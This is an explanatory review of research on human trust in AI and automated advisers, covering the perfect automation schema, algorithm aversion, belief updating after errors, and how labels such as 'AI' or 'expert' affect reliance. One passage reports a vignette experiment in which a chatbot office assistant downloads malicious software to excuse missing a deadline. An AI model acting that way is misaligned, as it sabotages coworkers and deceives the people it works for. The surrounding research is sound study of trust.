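The Berlin study took place before chatbots based on large language models were in common use, and people may have raised their opinion of AI since then. ISPR's *People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026) describes a Wharton School study in which most people still said they would rather take ethical advice from a human. But they had trouble telling human advice from AI advice, and they trusted the AI more as they saw more of its guidance. Their initial preference was for a human over a computer, which is not quite the same as ranking an AI against a professional ethicist.

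In the debates about conspiracy theories described earlier, the language model was more persuasive when people thought it was human, even though none of the supposed humans was an expert on the theories. If people had trusted AI more than novices in these debates, the model should have been more persuasive when they thought it was an AI, so the ranking from the X-ray experiment may not apply to arguments about a person's own beliefs. Neither result suggests that people now rank AI above human experts.

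The comparison between experts and machines is also becoming less clear as experts start to use AI themselves. A patient who trusts a doctor, for example, may be trusting a language model that the doctor consulted. *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) treats trust in the expert, trust in the AI and trust in the two together separately, in a study of 77 people in simulated academic advising.

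Better systems alone will not necessarily change the ranking. People did not trust a neural network significantly more than a conventional program with a fixed algorithm in any of the three Berlin experiments, even though the researchers had described the neural network as innovative. If people pay so little attention to the type of machine, a more capable model may gain their trust only after they have used it and seen it do well.

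## What happens after a person first sees a machine err

According to the perfect automation schema, a mistake lowers people's trust in a machine more than it would lower their trust in a person, because they expected the machine to be almost perfect. Critics of the schema agree that trust falls after an error but doubt that it falls further for machines. The X-ray experiment, in which people forgave an AI about as readily as a human expert or novice, supports the critics.

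Some researchers measure how much people say they trust a machine after it errs, others measure how much people rely on its next piece of advice, and others record which adviser people choose for later decisions.

### How far one error should lower expectations

The schema combines high expectations with all-or-none thinking, and an error affects the two differently. A made-up case shows how, starting from the accuracy students expected in the soldier experiments, which was about 93% for the contrast detector and 77% for another student.

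Suppose a student holds both expectations as firmly as if they had already watched each adviser make 14 decisions. Statisticians call this a Beta prior worth 14 observations. The belief is graded, because the student allows for every level of accuracy between useless and perfect. If $m$ is the expected accuracy and $n$ is the number of observations the belief is worth, the student's expectation after one more decision should be

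$$\frac{nm}{n+1} \text{ after an error,} \qquad \frac{nm+1}{n+1} \text{ after a right answer.}$$

One error lowers the student's expectation of the detector from .93 to .87, and their expectation of the other student from .77 to .72. The expectation of the detector falls slightly more but is still much higher. If two graded beliefs are equally strong, seeing identical records for both can never reverse which one is higher.

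Another student thinks there is a 90% chance that the detector is perfect and a 10% chance that it is broken and right only half the time. This student expects it to be right 95% of the time. A perfect detector never errs, so a single error proves that this one is broken, and the student's expectation drops to 50%.

| Belief (illustration) | Before the error | After one error | After ten more right answers |
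|---|---|---|---|
| Graded, about the machine | .93 | .87 | .92 |
| Graded, about the person | .77 | .72 | .83 |
| All-or-none, about the machine | .95 | .50 | .50 |

The steep fall requires all-or-none belief, or something close to it. High expectations cannot explain it, because the two beliefs about the machine begin at almost the same level. A high expectation would also fall steeply if the student held it very weakly. If the 93% were based on the equivalent of only three observations, one error would lower it to .70. But as that number shrinks towards zero, a graded belief turns into the belief that the machine is either always right or always wrong.

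In the extreme, all-or-none case, right answers never restore the student's trust, because the student is certain that the detector is broken. In the earlier example, where even a working detector erred 2% of the time, a few right answers were enough to restore trust.

A larger fall in trust for the machine is therefore weaker evidence for the schema than it seems. Even with graded beliefs, one error nearly doubles the rate of mistakes the student expects from the detector, from 7% to 13%, but raises the rate expected from the other student only from 23% to 28%. People who rate their trust by how many mistakes they expect would report a much greater loss for the machine. A reversal, in which the machine starts out more trusted than a person and ends up less trusted after an identical record, is more informative. Graded beliefs could produce it only if the belief about the machine was held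 much less firmly to begin with.

### Distrust of a reliable detector

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) returned to the soldier task in three further studies with students at Cameron University, reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance*. The students considered the detector trustworthy and reliable at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable detectors, unless the researchers had explained why a detector might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when that trust was unwarranted.

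These results support the sequence the schema describes, in which people start with high trust, see the machine err and then distrust it. Distrust of a reliable aid is also a stronger reaction than one would expect from a student who simply revised a firm, graded belief. But a fall in trust in a machine cannot show that people would have lost less trust in a human adviser who made the same errors.

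The explanation may have helped students see the detector's reliability as a matter of degree. A student who thinks that a working detector never errs has to conclude from an error that it is broken. Once they learn that a shadow can have the shape of a soldier, they can believe that the detector works but occasionally makes mistakes. Alternatively, the explanation may simply have made the detector sound like well-understood equipment, which would help explain why students trusted it more even when they should not have.

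### Algorithm aversion

The best-known evidence that people avoid machines after seeing them err comes from forecasting. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied people choosing between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. Participants often chose the human, although such algorithms predict more accurately, and the researchers called this preference algorithm aversion. It was especially strong among people who had seen the algorithm perform, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

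Dietvorst and colleagues explain this by noting that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. The loss therefore showed in both what people thought of the algorithm and which forecaster they chose.

Choosing the human after watching the algorithm do better is stronger evidence for the schema than a fall in trust alone, because ordinary learning doesn't produce that reversal. A person who starts with equally strong, graded beliefs about both and expects more from the algorithm should prefer it by a wider margin after seeing it beat the human.

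Algorithm aversion is still broader than the schema. An error might lower a person's trust in a fixed formula more than in a human forecaster because they expect the human to learn from the mistake and the formula to repeat it. Pride and overconfidence could also matter when people choose between a formula and their own forecasts, as they seem to have when students chose whose decisions would earn them cafeteria coupons. A single choice between forecasters also does not show how long the aversion lasts.

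Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation among participants who hadn't first watched the algorithm fail, so their results may not conflict with these findings. People could prefer an algorithm while they know nothing about its record and turn against it when they see its mistakes, as the schema predicts.

The same pattern appears in research on advice. In his doctoral dissertation, *Mortal Versus Machine*, Prahl (2018) reports that people were less happy to receive advice from automated advisers than from human ones and thought the automated advisers were of lower quality. They also judged automated advisers more harshly after bad advice. However, as the title of one of his studies, "Utilized but Despised", suggests, people's stated opinions of an adviser may change more than their use of its advice.

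Prahl also varied whether the automated adviser replaced a human one, as when a company automates a job. People reacted more negatively when it did. The schema does not predict this, because someone who believes machines are nearly perfect should be equally surprised by an error whoever gave the advice before. People may have been harsher towards the machine because they compared it with its predecessor or resented the change, and neither reason requires a belief that machines are nearly perfect.

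### How long the loss lasts

Trust usually falls faster than it recovers. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a simulated system with an aid that identified faults and helped manage them. Some participants worked with the aid for longer than others before it failed, and the researchers also compared the effects of a first and a second failure. Failures had a stronger effect than correct recommendations on trust, automation bias and complacency (checking the automation too little).

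Ordinary learning can explain this imbalance. In the illustration, the student who expects the detector to be right 93% of the time lowers that figure by about six points after an error, but raises it by only half a point after a right answer. The error has about 13 times the effect because the student already expected a right answer. A person who reacts more strongly to failures than to successes may therefore be weighing the evidence correctly.

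Recovery times are misleading for the same reason. The student with graded beliefs needs to see 14 right answers in a row from the detector before trust in it returns to .93, but only four from the other student before trust returns to .77. If an experiment stopped after ten right answers, trust in the person would have recovered fully, but trust in the machine would not have. A researcher might take this as a sign of prejudice against machines, even though the student had treated both advisers the same way.

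If belief in machines were all-or-none, trust would instead stay low through a long run of good advice. Trust recovered in the X-ray experiment, so most participants cannot have decided that the AI was broken for good. A few might have decided this without changing the average much.

### Which errors do the most damage

Errors may damage trust more when the person could have got the answer right themselves. Two target-detection experiments published in 2006 tested this. In one, an automated aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the other, it either missed targets or gave false alarms, on difficult trials only or on both easy and difficult trials. Participants who saw the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, where they most needed help.

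This could happen because people judge machines by human standards. Someone who cannot add two numbers probably can't do calculus, so a person's failure on an easy problem is strong evidence that they will fail harder ones. A computer program's failure is weaker evidence, because the program may fail at something a child can do and still succeed at something few adults can. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a paper that supports this explanation. In the paper's laboratory experiments, people assumed that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI, so they inferred too much from an AI's failures on easy tasks and its successes on hard ones.

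This explanation is almost the opposite of the schema. A person who thinks a machine is perfect should be as surprised by an error on a difficult task as by one on an easy task, since a perfect machine makes neither. If errors on easy tasks damage trust more, even when people notice both kinds equally, people are probably treating the machine like a person with uneven skills.

In the 2006 experiments, however, as in the soldier task, participants probably noticed more of the easy errors, and that alone could explain why those errors did more damage.

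Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, avoided this problem by making every error visible. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents each time it succeeded. Under the bidding rules, their best strategy was to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

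People who had seen more errors bid less, but the kind of error made little difference. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 5 cents or more, so a smaller effect is possible. But errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' stated expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones did, another case in which opinion and reliance did not change together.

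The bids also bear on all-or-none thinking:

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of a chance to use the tool, if it keeps succeeding at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

Bids fell steadily with the number of errors participants saw, though by much less than the tool's value did. If most participants had decided after one error that the tool was broken, further errors should have made little difference. But participants who saw only one error still bid far less than the tool's record justified. That error may have greatly reduced their trust, but they may also have been cautious with money or unsure of their ability to write descriptions for the tool. The experiment could not separate these explanations because it lacked a group that saw no errors.

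Anthis and colleagues suggest that people mind an odd pattern of errors less if they can learn it. Nobody distrusts a calculator for being superhuman at arithmetic but useless at conversation. In the experiment, the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, so participants could easily see where the tool failed. Someone who uses a chatbot for unrelated questions over several weeks may never find such a pattern, so the result might not hold for them.

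The consequences of an error may also affect trust, but much of the research concerns blame instead. People can blame a machine for a terrible accident without thinking that it often makes mistakes. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) describes an experiment by Hong in which 248 people read about car accidents. Participants blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, and more severe accidents increased the blame. In a study by Stuart and Kneer with 513 people, however, participants blamed an AI less than a human or a corporation for a decision that caused harm.

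The consequences of an error can affect whether a person checks a machine, even if they don't affect how accurate the person thinks it is. Suppose that an undetected error costs $100, and that a check costs $10 and catches every error. If the person expects the machine to be 93% accurate, the average loss from not checking is $7, which is less than the cost of a check. At 87%, the average loss rises to $13, and checking becomes worthwhile. If one error lowers the person's estimate from 93% to 87%, they can sensibly go from never checking to always checking, so a sudden change in reliance doesn't prove that trust has suddenly collapsed.

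### Changing one's mind about a language model

A language model can be good at one task and poor at another, which makes its errors harder to interpret. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, asked 240 people to judge grammar, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. A simulated AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task, with the tasks in random order. On each trial they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

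Before each task, the researchers also asked participants how accurate they would think the AI was if its next answer turned out to be right, and if it turned out to be wrong. The answers show how strong a participant's belief is. For example, if a person expects 80% accuracy and would move to 82% after a right answer or 72% after a wrong one, their belief is as strong as one based on nine observations.

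These questions could be a good way to find all-or-none thinkers before they see any errors, which researchers otherwise try to do with a questionnaire. The all-or-none student in the illustration would answer 95%, 97% and 50%, which corresponds to a belief that carries about as much weight as one observation.

Biswas and colleagues used each person's answers to calculate how far they should move after every trial, and found that people moved in the right direction but, on average, only about half as far. This seems to contradict the idea that errors destroy trust in machines, but the standard was each person's own forecast of how they would react, so someone who expected to drop 40 points after an error and dropped 20 would count as underreacting. The estimate also pools right and wrong answers, and the study had no human adviser for comparison.

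Participants also carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. An estimate 10 points higher at the end of one task went with an estimate about 3 or 4 points higher at the start of the next. The researchers consider this irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard is probably too strict, since the AI was the same throughout, and a program that fails at grammar may well have been badly made in other ways. Some of the correlation may also come from people who trust automation in general and so give high estimates for every task.

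People who thought the AI was more accurate were more likely to let it answer, and those who were confident in themselves were less likely to, after controlling for their opinion of the AI. By the researchers' estimates, a fall in expected accuracy from 93% to 87% would reduce the odds of letting the AI answer by about a tenth, while a fall from 95% to 50% would more than halve them. The difference between graded and all-or-none belief should therefore show in what people do as well as in what they report.

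### Holding one system's error against others

People may also think less of other machines after one fails. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants on failures in government services, such as the allocation of benefits. Participants generalized more from one AI's failure to other AI systems than from one person's failure to other people. The researchers attribute this to people's tendency to see the members of a group they don't belong to as much alike, since people seem to see AI systems the same way.

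This kind of generalisation also affects whether people want to use other systems. Biswas and colleagues cite research by Richardson and others in which people used several algorithms for different predictions. After one performed badly, people were less willing to use the others, even though the algorithms were unrelated.

Manoli and colleagues studied moral wrongs instead of inaccurate advice. In their first experiment, 720 people read about a human or chatbot assistant at an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant disrupted its coworkers' work by downloading malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. Participants who read this version thought worse of the assistant and of assistants of the same kind, human or chatbot, in general. The effect on opinions of the group did not differ significantly between humans and chatbots.

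A second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name and asked participants about AIs or humans in general. This time, the wrongdoing lowered their opinion of AIs as a group but not of humans as a group, even though they judged the individual AI less harshly than the individual human.

The contrast between the two experiments suggests that the breadth of the group matters. Everyone has met many humans, so one more bad example should hardly change their view of humans in general. Most people have much less experience of AI, and by the formula above, a belief based on fewer observations changes more after the same evidence. People could therefore generalise more from one AI's failure without holding AI to a different standard.

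Generalising from one machine's error to other machines can also be correct. Hospitals that use the same diagnostic program share its faults, while doctors who trained at the same university may have quite different weaknesses. An error by one copy of a language model is good evidence about the other copies, and probably some evidence about models trained in similar ways. It is much weaker evidence about a spreadsheet or a contrast detector. Researchers could test whether people see this difference by showing them a chatbot's error and then asking how accurate they expect another copy of it, a rival company's chatbot and a pocket calculator to be.

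If people do generalise this widely, the perfect automation schema may fade over time. A person who has watched a chatbot invent a fact might expect less from the next automated aid they meet. This could partly explain why people in recent experiments trusted an AI less than a human expert from the start, although the choice of an expert for comparison also matters. An experiment would have to vary both the adviser and people's earlier experience of AI to tell how much each contributes.

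## Whether calling a system AI, expert or advanced changes reliance

People often have to decide whether to trust a machine when they know little more than what it is called. Researchers can test how much the label matters by giving two randomly assigned groups identical advice and telling one that it comes from an AI and the other that it comes from a person or a simpler program. If the groups respond differently, the difference must come from what people believe about the source.

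Varying how a system is described avoids the main weakness of studies that measure belief with a questionnaire, since the researchers control the description. But a description can be useful information. Someone who follows an "expert" more than a "novice" is behaving sensibly if people usually use those words truthfully. An effect of labels therefore shows that beliefs about the source affect reliance, but not that those beliefs are wrong.

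A label might improve people's opinion of a system without changing how much of its advice they accept. Researchers have seldom measured whether a label makes people accept more wrong advice.

### Described expertise

In *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (1998), Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga gave 84 people advice labelled as coming from either an expert system or a human adviser. The arguments were the same, but participants thought the expert system was more objective and rational. This belief is close to the machine heuristic, which Sundar described ten years later. According to Logg and colleagues, participants also agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from the expert system.

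The format of the advice may also have mattered. Participants thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and was written as production rules, the "if this, then that" statements used to build such programs. The label may be more convincing when the advice looks like a program's output.

However, participants might have responded to the claim of expertise in the name "expert system" rather than to the machine, especially if they thought of the human adviser as an ordinary person.

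Human-factors researchers call an adviser's described level of expertise its pedigree. Madhavan (2005), in *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability*, studied pedigree along with the type of adviser and its actual reliability. *Who's the real expert here?* used similar descriptions in a task where participants chose a route for a military convoy with help from a human and an automated adviser. Participants tended to trust the human more, unless the automated adviser was described as far more expert.

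Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, reversed people's preference between a human and a machine adviser by changing only how each was described. Workers on Mechanical Turk answered questions such as what percentage of a mixed colour was purple, or how many people out of 100 would find one of two paintings more creative. They then saw a suggestion and answered again. The suggestion was always the participant's first answer plus or minus 6 to 9 points, so the quality of the advice could not favour either adviser.

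In the first experiment, one adviser was an AI with a name such as "Galaxy II" and the other was a fellow worker. Hou and Jung told participants that each had scored higher than most people in an earlier experiment. Participants moved 57% of the way towards the AI's suggestions and 45% of the way towards the worker's. In the second experiment, the human adviser was a group of experienced experts, and the machine was an algorithm that combined several workers' answers. Participants moved 58% of the way towards the experts' suggestions and 45% of the way towards the algorithm's.

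Another experiment compared six descriptions. Each participant received advice from one human source and one machine source and rated each source's expertise on three seven-point items.

| Description of the adviser | How far people moved towards the advice | Expertise rating (sum of three items) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with years of experience | 69% | 17.2 |
| AI that had scored higher than most participants | 61% | 16.5 |
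| Computer picked at random from an earlier experiment | 56% | 15.4 |
| Algorithm that combined several workers' answers | 51% | 15.5 |
| Person picked at random from an earlier experiment | 44% | 12.6 |
| Worker who had scored higher than most participants | 41% | 14.0 |

The human descriptions differed by as much as 28 percentage points, while the machine descriptions differed by at most 10. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Hou and Jung found significant differences only between the experts and the two other human sources. With about 43 people per description, the gap between "AI" and "algorithm" has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way, so it could easily be due to chance. The word "AI" may have some effect, but calling a person an expert clearly had a larger one.

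This supports the sceptic's claim that people follow expertise, but when the AI and the worker had the same credential, people still followed the AI more, as they had in the first experiment. "Higher than most" could mean slightly above average or close to perfect, and people may have imagined a better score for the AI. If so, they used a belief about machines to fill in what the description left out, much as the perfect automation schema predicts. People also followed the AI more when both advisers were picked at random, but that difference was not significant.

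The effects on people's answers were small. A difference of 12 percentage points in influence, applied to advice that was 6 to 9 points from a participant's own answer, changes that answer by about one point out of 100. The advice was never far enough away to look absurd, so the experiments can't show whether an impressive label would make people accept an obvious mistake.

Hou and Jung also removed most of their participants, keeping 47 of 120 in the first experiment, 36 of 120 in the second and 129 of 408 in the last. They had planned for this after a pilot study in which many workers seemed to move the sliders at random. One rule excluded anyone who moved past the advice, or away from it, by more than half the distance between their first answer and the advice, so the results describe people who used the advice in a fairly orderly way.

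### "Algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence"

Researchers have used at least ten terms for systems that make or support decisions, often without explaining why they chose one. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, point out that the term is often most of what participants learn about the system. If the terms suggest different things, two studies of the same question could get different results because they used different terms.

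In their first experiment, they assigned each of 397 people one of ten terms and asked what the person associated with it. "Artificial intelligence" scored 4.01 out of 5 for competence, compared with 3.74 for "algorithm" and 3.44 for "sophisticated statistical model". But "computer" scored 4.23, so a term didn't have to sound advanced to suggest competence. Differences between terms explained 18% of the variation in competence ratings.

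The term made no significant difference when the same people judged whether the system could do 13 tasks better than a human. The tasks ranged from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, and people's judgments differed sharply from task to task whatever the system was called. Langer and colleagues suggest that comparing the system with humans led people to think of every system simply as "not a human". A term could therefore affect how people judge a machine alone but not how they choose between the machine and a person.

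In the second experiment, 622 people read about either a human manager or a system described with one of six terms. In one story, the manager or system evaluated an employee from recordings of customer calls, and in the other it assigned an employee to check factory machinery. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the decision to be a good one.

| Who or what decides | Trust in evaluating an employee | Trust in assigning maintenance work |
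|---|---|---|
| Manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

People trusted the "sophisticated statistical model" more than the "artificial intelligence" to evaluate an employee, by 1.19 points, or about one standard deviation. But they trusted the statistical model least of the six systems to assign maintenance work, and it had seemed the least competent of the ten in the first experiment. The term that suggested the most ability was therefore not the one people trusted most to evaluate an employee.

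The task affected trust more than the term did. Trust in the "artificial intelligence" was 2.46 points higher for assigning maintenance than for evaluating an employee, about twice the largest difference between terms. This is hard to reconcile with a general belief that machines are nearly always right, which should raise trust in both tasks.

The second experiment partly repeated a study by Lee, who found no significant difference in people's trust in a manager and an "algorithm" when they assigned work. Langer and colleagues also found no significant difference when they called the system a "computer program" or "robot", but people trusted the manager more when they used any of the other four terms, including Lee's "algorithm". This doesn't show that terminology caused the difference from Lee's study, since the two studies disagreed even when they used the same word.

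Another of their examples has a similar problem. Lee found that people preferred a human manager to an "algorithm" for hiring, while Marcinkowski and others found that people preferred an "AI technology" to a human in a similar selection task. Langer and colleagues suggest that the different terms partly explain this disagreement. But in their own experiment, people trusted an "algorithm" more than an "artificial intelligence" to evaluate an employee, so the difference in terms would have shifted the two earlier results in the opposite direction.

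Participants in all of these experiments rated an imagined system and received no advice from it, so the results do not show whether people who rate "AI" lower would also reject more of its recommendations. The terms may also mean something different to people who now use AI systems every day.

### Promised performance

A label can also state how accurate a system is. Hou and Jung describe nine studies by Bigman and Gray on moral decisions by machines and people, most of which found a preference for people. In one exception, the description gave a medical computer system a 95% success rate and a doctor 75%, and participants preferred the computer. This shows that a large enough difference in stated accuracy can outweigh a dislike of machine decisions. It is not evidence of exaggerated faith in machines, because the computer was the better choice if the figures were true.

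Researchers can separate expectations from performance more completely by using a sham AI that does nothing. The method comes from medicine, where a patient may feel better after taking a pill with no active ingredient. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, asked people to rearrange letters into words and told some of them that a system would adjust the difficulty to help them, although it never did.

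Their first experiment, with 255 people in the analysis, compared two supposed systems with no system. One would adjust the puzzles' difficulty based on the participant's errors, and the other would use a neural network to read heart rate and emotions through a webcam. People expected to do better with the error-based system than with no system, but the webcam system had no significant effect on expectations. The advanced description therefore did not raise expectations more than the plain one.

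The webcam system did raise expectations in the second experiment, in which 75 people tried both conditions. Before each set of 40 puzzles, they predicted how many they would solve:

| | Predicted | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| With the supposed AI | 24.4 | 24.5 |
| Without it | 21.1 | 24.3 |

The supposed AI made almost no difference to performance. Predictions for the AI condition were accurate on average, but those for the other condition were too low, which suggests that the mistake was mainly to underestimate what people could do without the AI. People who compare a machine with themselves could likewise over-rely on it because they underestimate their own ability, even if they judge the machine accurately.

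Warning people that an AI system is unreliable may not lower their expectations of it. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, told participants that an AI would adjust the pace of a task to their stress, measured through electrodes. The AI was a sham. The task was to identify a letter shown for a twentieth of a second. One group read that the system was reliable and had improved performance, and the other that it was unreliable and had made people perform worse. Both groups expected to do better with it. An online study with 95 people likewise found that negative descriptions did not lower expectations.

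The two sham-AI studies made different comparisons, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether descriptions matter. Kosch and colleagues compared an AI with no AI, while Kloft and colleagues compared a praised AI with a criticised one. People may expect help from anything they think is an AI and pay little attention to how it is described. Students in the soldier experiments likewise expected very few errors from the detector despite a warning.

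The result has other possible explanations. The laboratory study analysed only 64 people, 31 given the positive description and 33 the negative one, so it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Participants may also have doubted that researchers would test a system that made people worse at a task. Expecting some improvement is also a much weaker belief than expecting a system to be nearly always right.

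Expectations may affect behaviour even if the AI does nothing. Kloft and colleagues found that participants performed slightly better when they thought the system was active. Using a statistical model of reaction times, they attributed this to faster gathering of information. They also cite an experiment by Villa and others in which high expectations of a sham AI led people to take more risks. The AI gave no advice in either case, so these effects are not deference. But they could strengthen it, because someone who performs better while a useless system is switched on has reason to think the system works.

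### When an AI label lowers acceptance

Disclosing that advice comes from an AI can make it less persuasive. In the debates about conspiracy theories described earlier, a language model was less persuasive when labelled as an AI than when labelled as a human. Kloft and colleagues also cite a study in which people rated AI-generated art less favourably when it was labelled as AI-generated than when it was attributed to a human.

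*Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* reports that human experts' willingness to accept AI advice also varied with what the AI recommended. Its four studies of investment decisions included two randomised experiments and a field study. The experts thought that AI was good at using explicit knowledge, which people can write down, but were less confident that it could use tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and find hard to put into words. The same label can therefore make some of a system's recommendations more convincing and others less so.

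Most of these experiments compare an AI label with a human label, whereas a disclosure rule usually adds an AI label where there was none. The effects will differ if many people already suspect that unlabelled advice comes from a machine. Suppose that people accept 50% of advice they attribute to a human and 40% of advice they attribute to an AI. If 60% of readers assume that an unlabelled answer comes from an AI, acceptance without a label is 44%, and disclosure lowers it by 4 points, compared with the 10-point difference between the human and AI labels. An experiment on disclosure therefore needs a group that sees no label, and should ask that group who they think wrote the advice.

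Expert personas raise another difficulty, because a language model instructed to answer as a doctor may write a longer or more confident answer than it would without the instruction. If people follow the "doctor" more, the cause could be the title or the text. To isolate the title's effect, researchers would have to show everyone the same answer and change only the title above it. The same applies to model names, because a newer model's answers may really be better.

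### How long a label lasts

A label should matter less as people gain experience of the system. Suppose that two groups read different descriptions of the same detector, so that one expects 93% accuracy and the other 77%. If both expectations are graded, and each is worth $n$ observations, then after both groups have seen the same $k$ decisions,

$$\text{remaining gap} = \frac{n}{n+k} \times \text{initial gap}$$

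With $n = 14$, the initial gap of 16 points falls to 8 after 14 decisions and to about 2 after 100. This assumes that people learn whether each decision was right. Someone who asks a chatbot about the law and never finds out whether the answer was correct has no evidence to use in place of the label, so the label's effect could last indefinitely.

In the second word-puzzle experiment, people still rated their performance with the supposed AI higher after finishing both sets of puzzles, although they had done equally well without it. The difference between conditions had an effect size of .45, down from .64 before they began, but Kosch and colleagues found no reliable evidence that it had changed. Although people could count the words they solved, they could not see what the AI was supposedly doing, so they may have learned little about it from the task.

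Some evidence suggests that people can keep preferring a machine's advice even after seeing it err. Logg and colleagues cite Dijkstra (1999), *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, as showing this for an expert system. In the X-ray experiment, people forgave the AI and the human advisers about equally, which would have left the initial differences in trust largely intact.

An impressive label can also backfire. Kosch and colleagues describe a study by Michalco and others in which people saw positive, neutral or negative ratings of a computer game before playing it. People who saw positive ratings rated a game higher if it met their expectations, but rated an unenjoyable game lower than they otherwise would have. The perfect automation schema allows for this kind of reversal, but the formula above does not, because its gap shrinks without ever changing sign. To test this directly,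 researchers could show people the same errors from a system described as "advanced" and one described as "experimental", then measure whether people ended up relying less on the advanced one.

### Wrong advice

A label that makes people accept more advice can help or harm them, depending on whether the system or the person is right more often when they disagree. Suppose a person and a system choose between two answers and disagree on 40 questions. The system is right on 28 of them and the person on 12. An "expert" label raises the share of disagreements in which the person switches from 30% to 45%, whether or not the advice is right. The person then corrects about 4 more of their own mistakes and gives up about 2 more right answers, so they do better overall. If the system were right on only 12 of the 40, the same label would lead to about 2 extra corrections and 4 extra mistakes.

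Calling a system AI, expert or advanced increases over-reliance whether or not the system deserves the label, because people follow more of its wrong advice. The label lowers their accuracy only when it is undeserved. This matters in practice because a company can give good and bad products the same label, and buyers may have no easy way to tell them apart.

The main label experiments did not measure whether a label makes people accept incorrect advice. Langer and colleagues collected opinions, the sham-AI systems gave no recommendations, and Hou and Jung generated advice from each person's own answer without regard to whether it was right. Dijkstra did study agreement with incorrect advice but did not compare labels. A better experiment would give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong advice, vary only the label, and let people check the advice against a reliable source. If an "AI"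 label made people check less and accept more errors that checking would have revealed, that result would link belief in machines to automation bias much more directly than a higher rating or a larger average change of mind.

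## Whether measured beliefs identify the people who over-rely

Label experiments compare groups, so they don't show which members of a group defer most. To find that out, researchers have to measure each person's beliefs about machines and test whether they predict the person's behavior. If belief in machine infallibility causes over-reliance, the strongest believers should accept more wrong advice than others given the same advice.

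Few studies have directly tested whether measured beliefs predict over-reliance. Most relate belief to how much people say they trust a machine or how often they agree with it. Both are weaker evidence of over-reliance, because a person can trust a machine highly or agree with it often and still reject most of its wrong advice.

### Trust, agreement and acceptance of wrong advice

In a made-up example, three people each receive ten right and ten wrong recommendations, and can check all of them against a reliable source.

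| Person | Reported trust (0–100) | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 55% |
| B | 60 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 55% |
| C | 60 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 95% |

Person A reports the most trust but accepts the least wrong advice. A and B agree with the machine equally often, although B accepts five times as much wrong advice. C trusts the machine no more than B does but accepts nearly everything, perhaps to save effort. A researcher who measured only trust would pick A as the person most likely to over-rely, and one who measured only agreement couldn't tell A from B.

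A regression on single decisions keeps these outcomes apart. If $H$ is the strength of a person's belief, measured beforehand, and $W$ is 1 when the advice is wrong and 0 when it is right, then

$$\text{log odds of accepting} = b_0 + b_1 H + b_2 W + b_3 (H \times W)$$

The effect of belief on accepting wrong advice is $b_1 + b_3$, which should be positive under the authority hypothesis. If $b_3$ is zero, believers accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong. If $b_3$ is positive, they are also worse at telling right advice from wrong. A correlation between belief and overall agreement does not separate these effects.

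The perfect automation schema makes the test harder because it predicts that believers rely too much on automation before they notice an error and too little afterwards. Suppose believers accept 80% of wrong advice until they notice an error and 30% afterwards, while everyone else accepts 50% throughout. If believers notice their first error after four of ten wrong recommendations, they accept five of the ten on average, the same as everyone else. The correlation between belief and acceptance over the whole session would be zero even though belief had changed behaviour in both periods, so researchers need to analyse the periods separately.

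### The perfect automation schema questionnaire

Stephanie Merritt and three colleagues published the first questionnaire for the schema in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*. People rate its ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from each of its two subscales: "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions" for high expectations, and "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken" for all-or-none thinking.

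In two studies, participants answered the questionnaire, worked with imperfect automated aids and reported their trust. Their answers fitted the proposed division into two subscales. The researchers also treated the questionnaire as measuring something separate from general readiness to trust machines and from trust in the particular aid, because its scores differed enough from measures of both.

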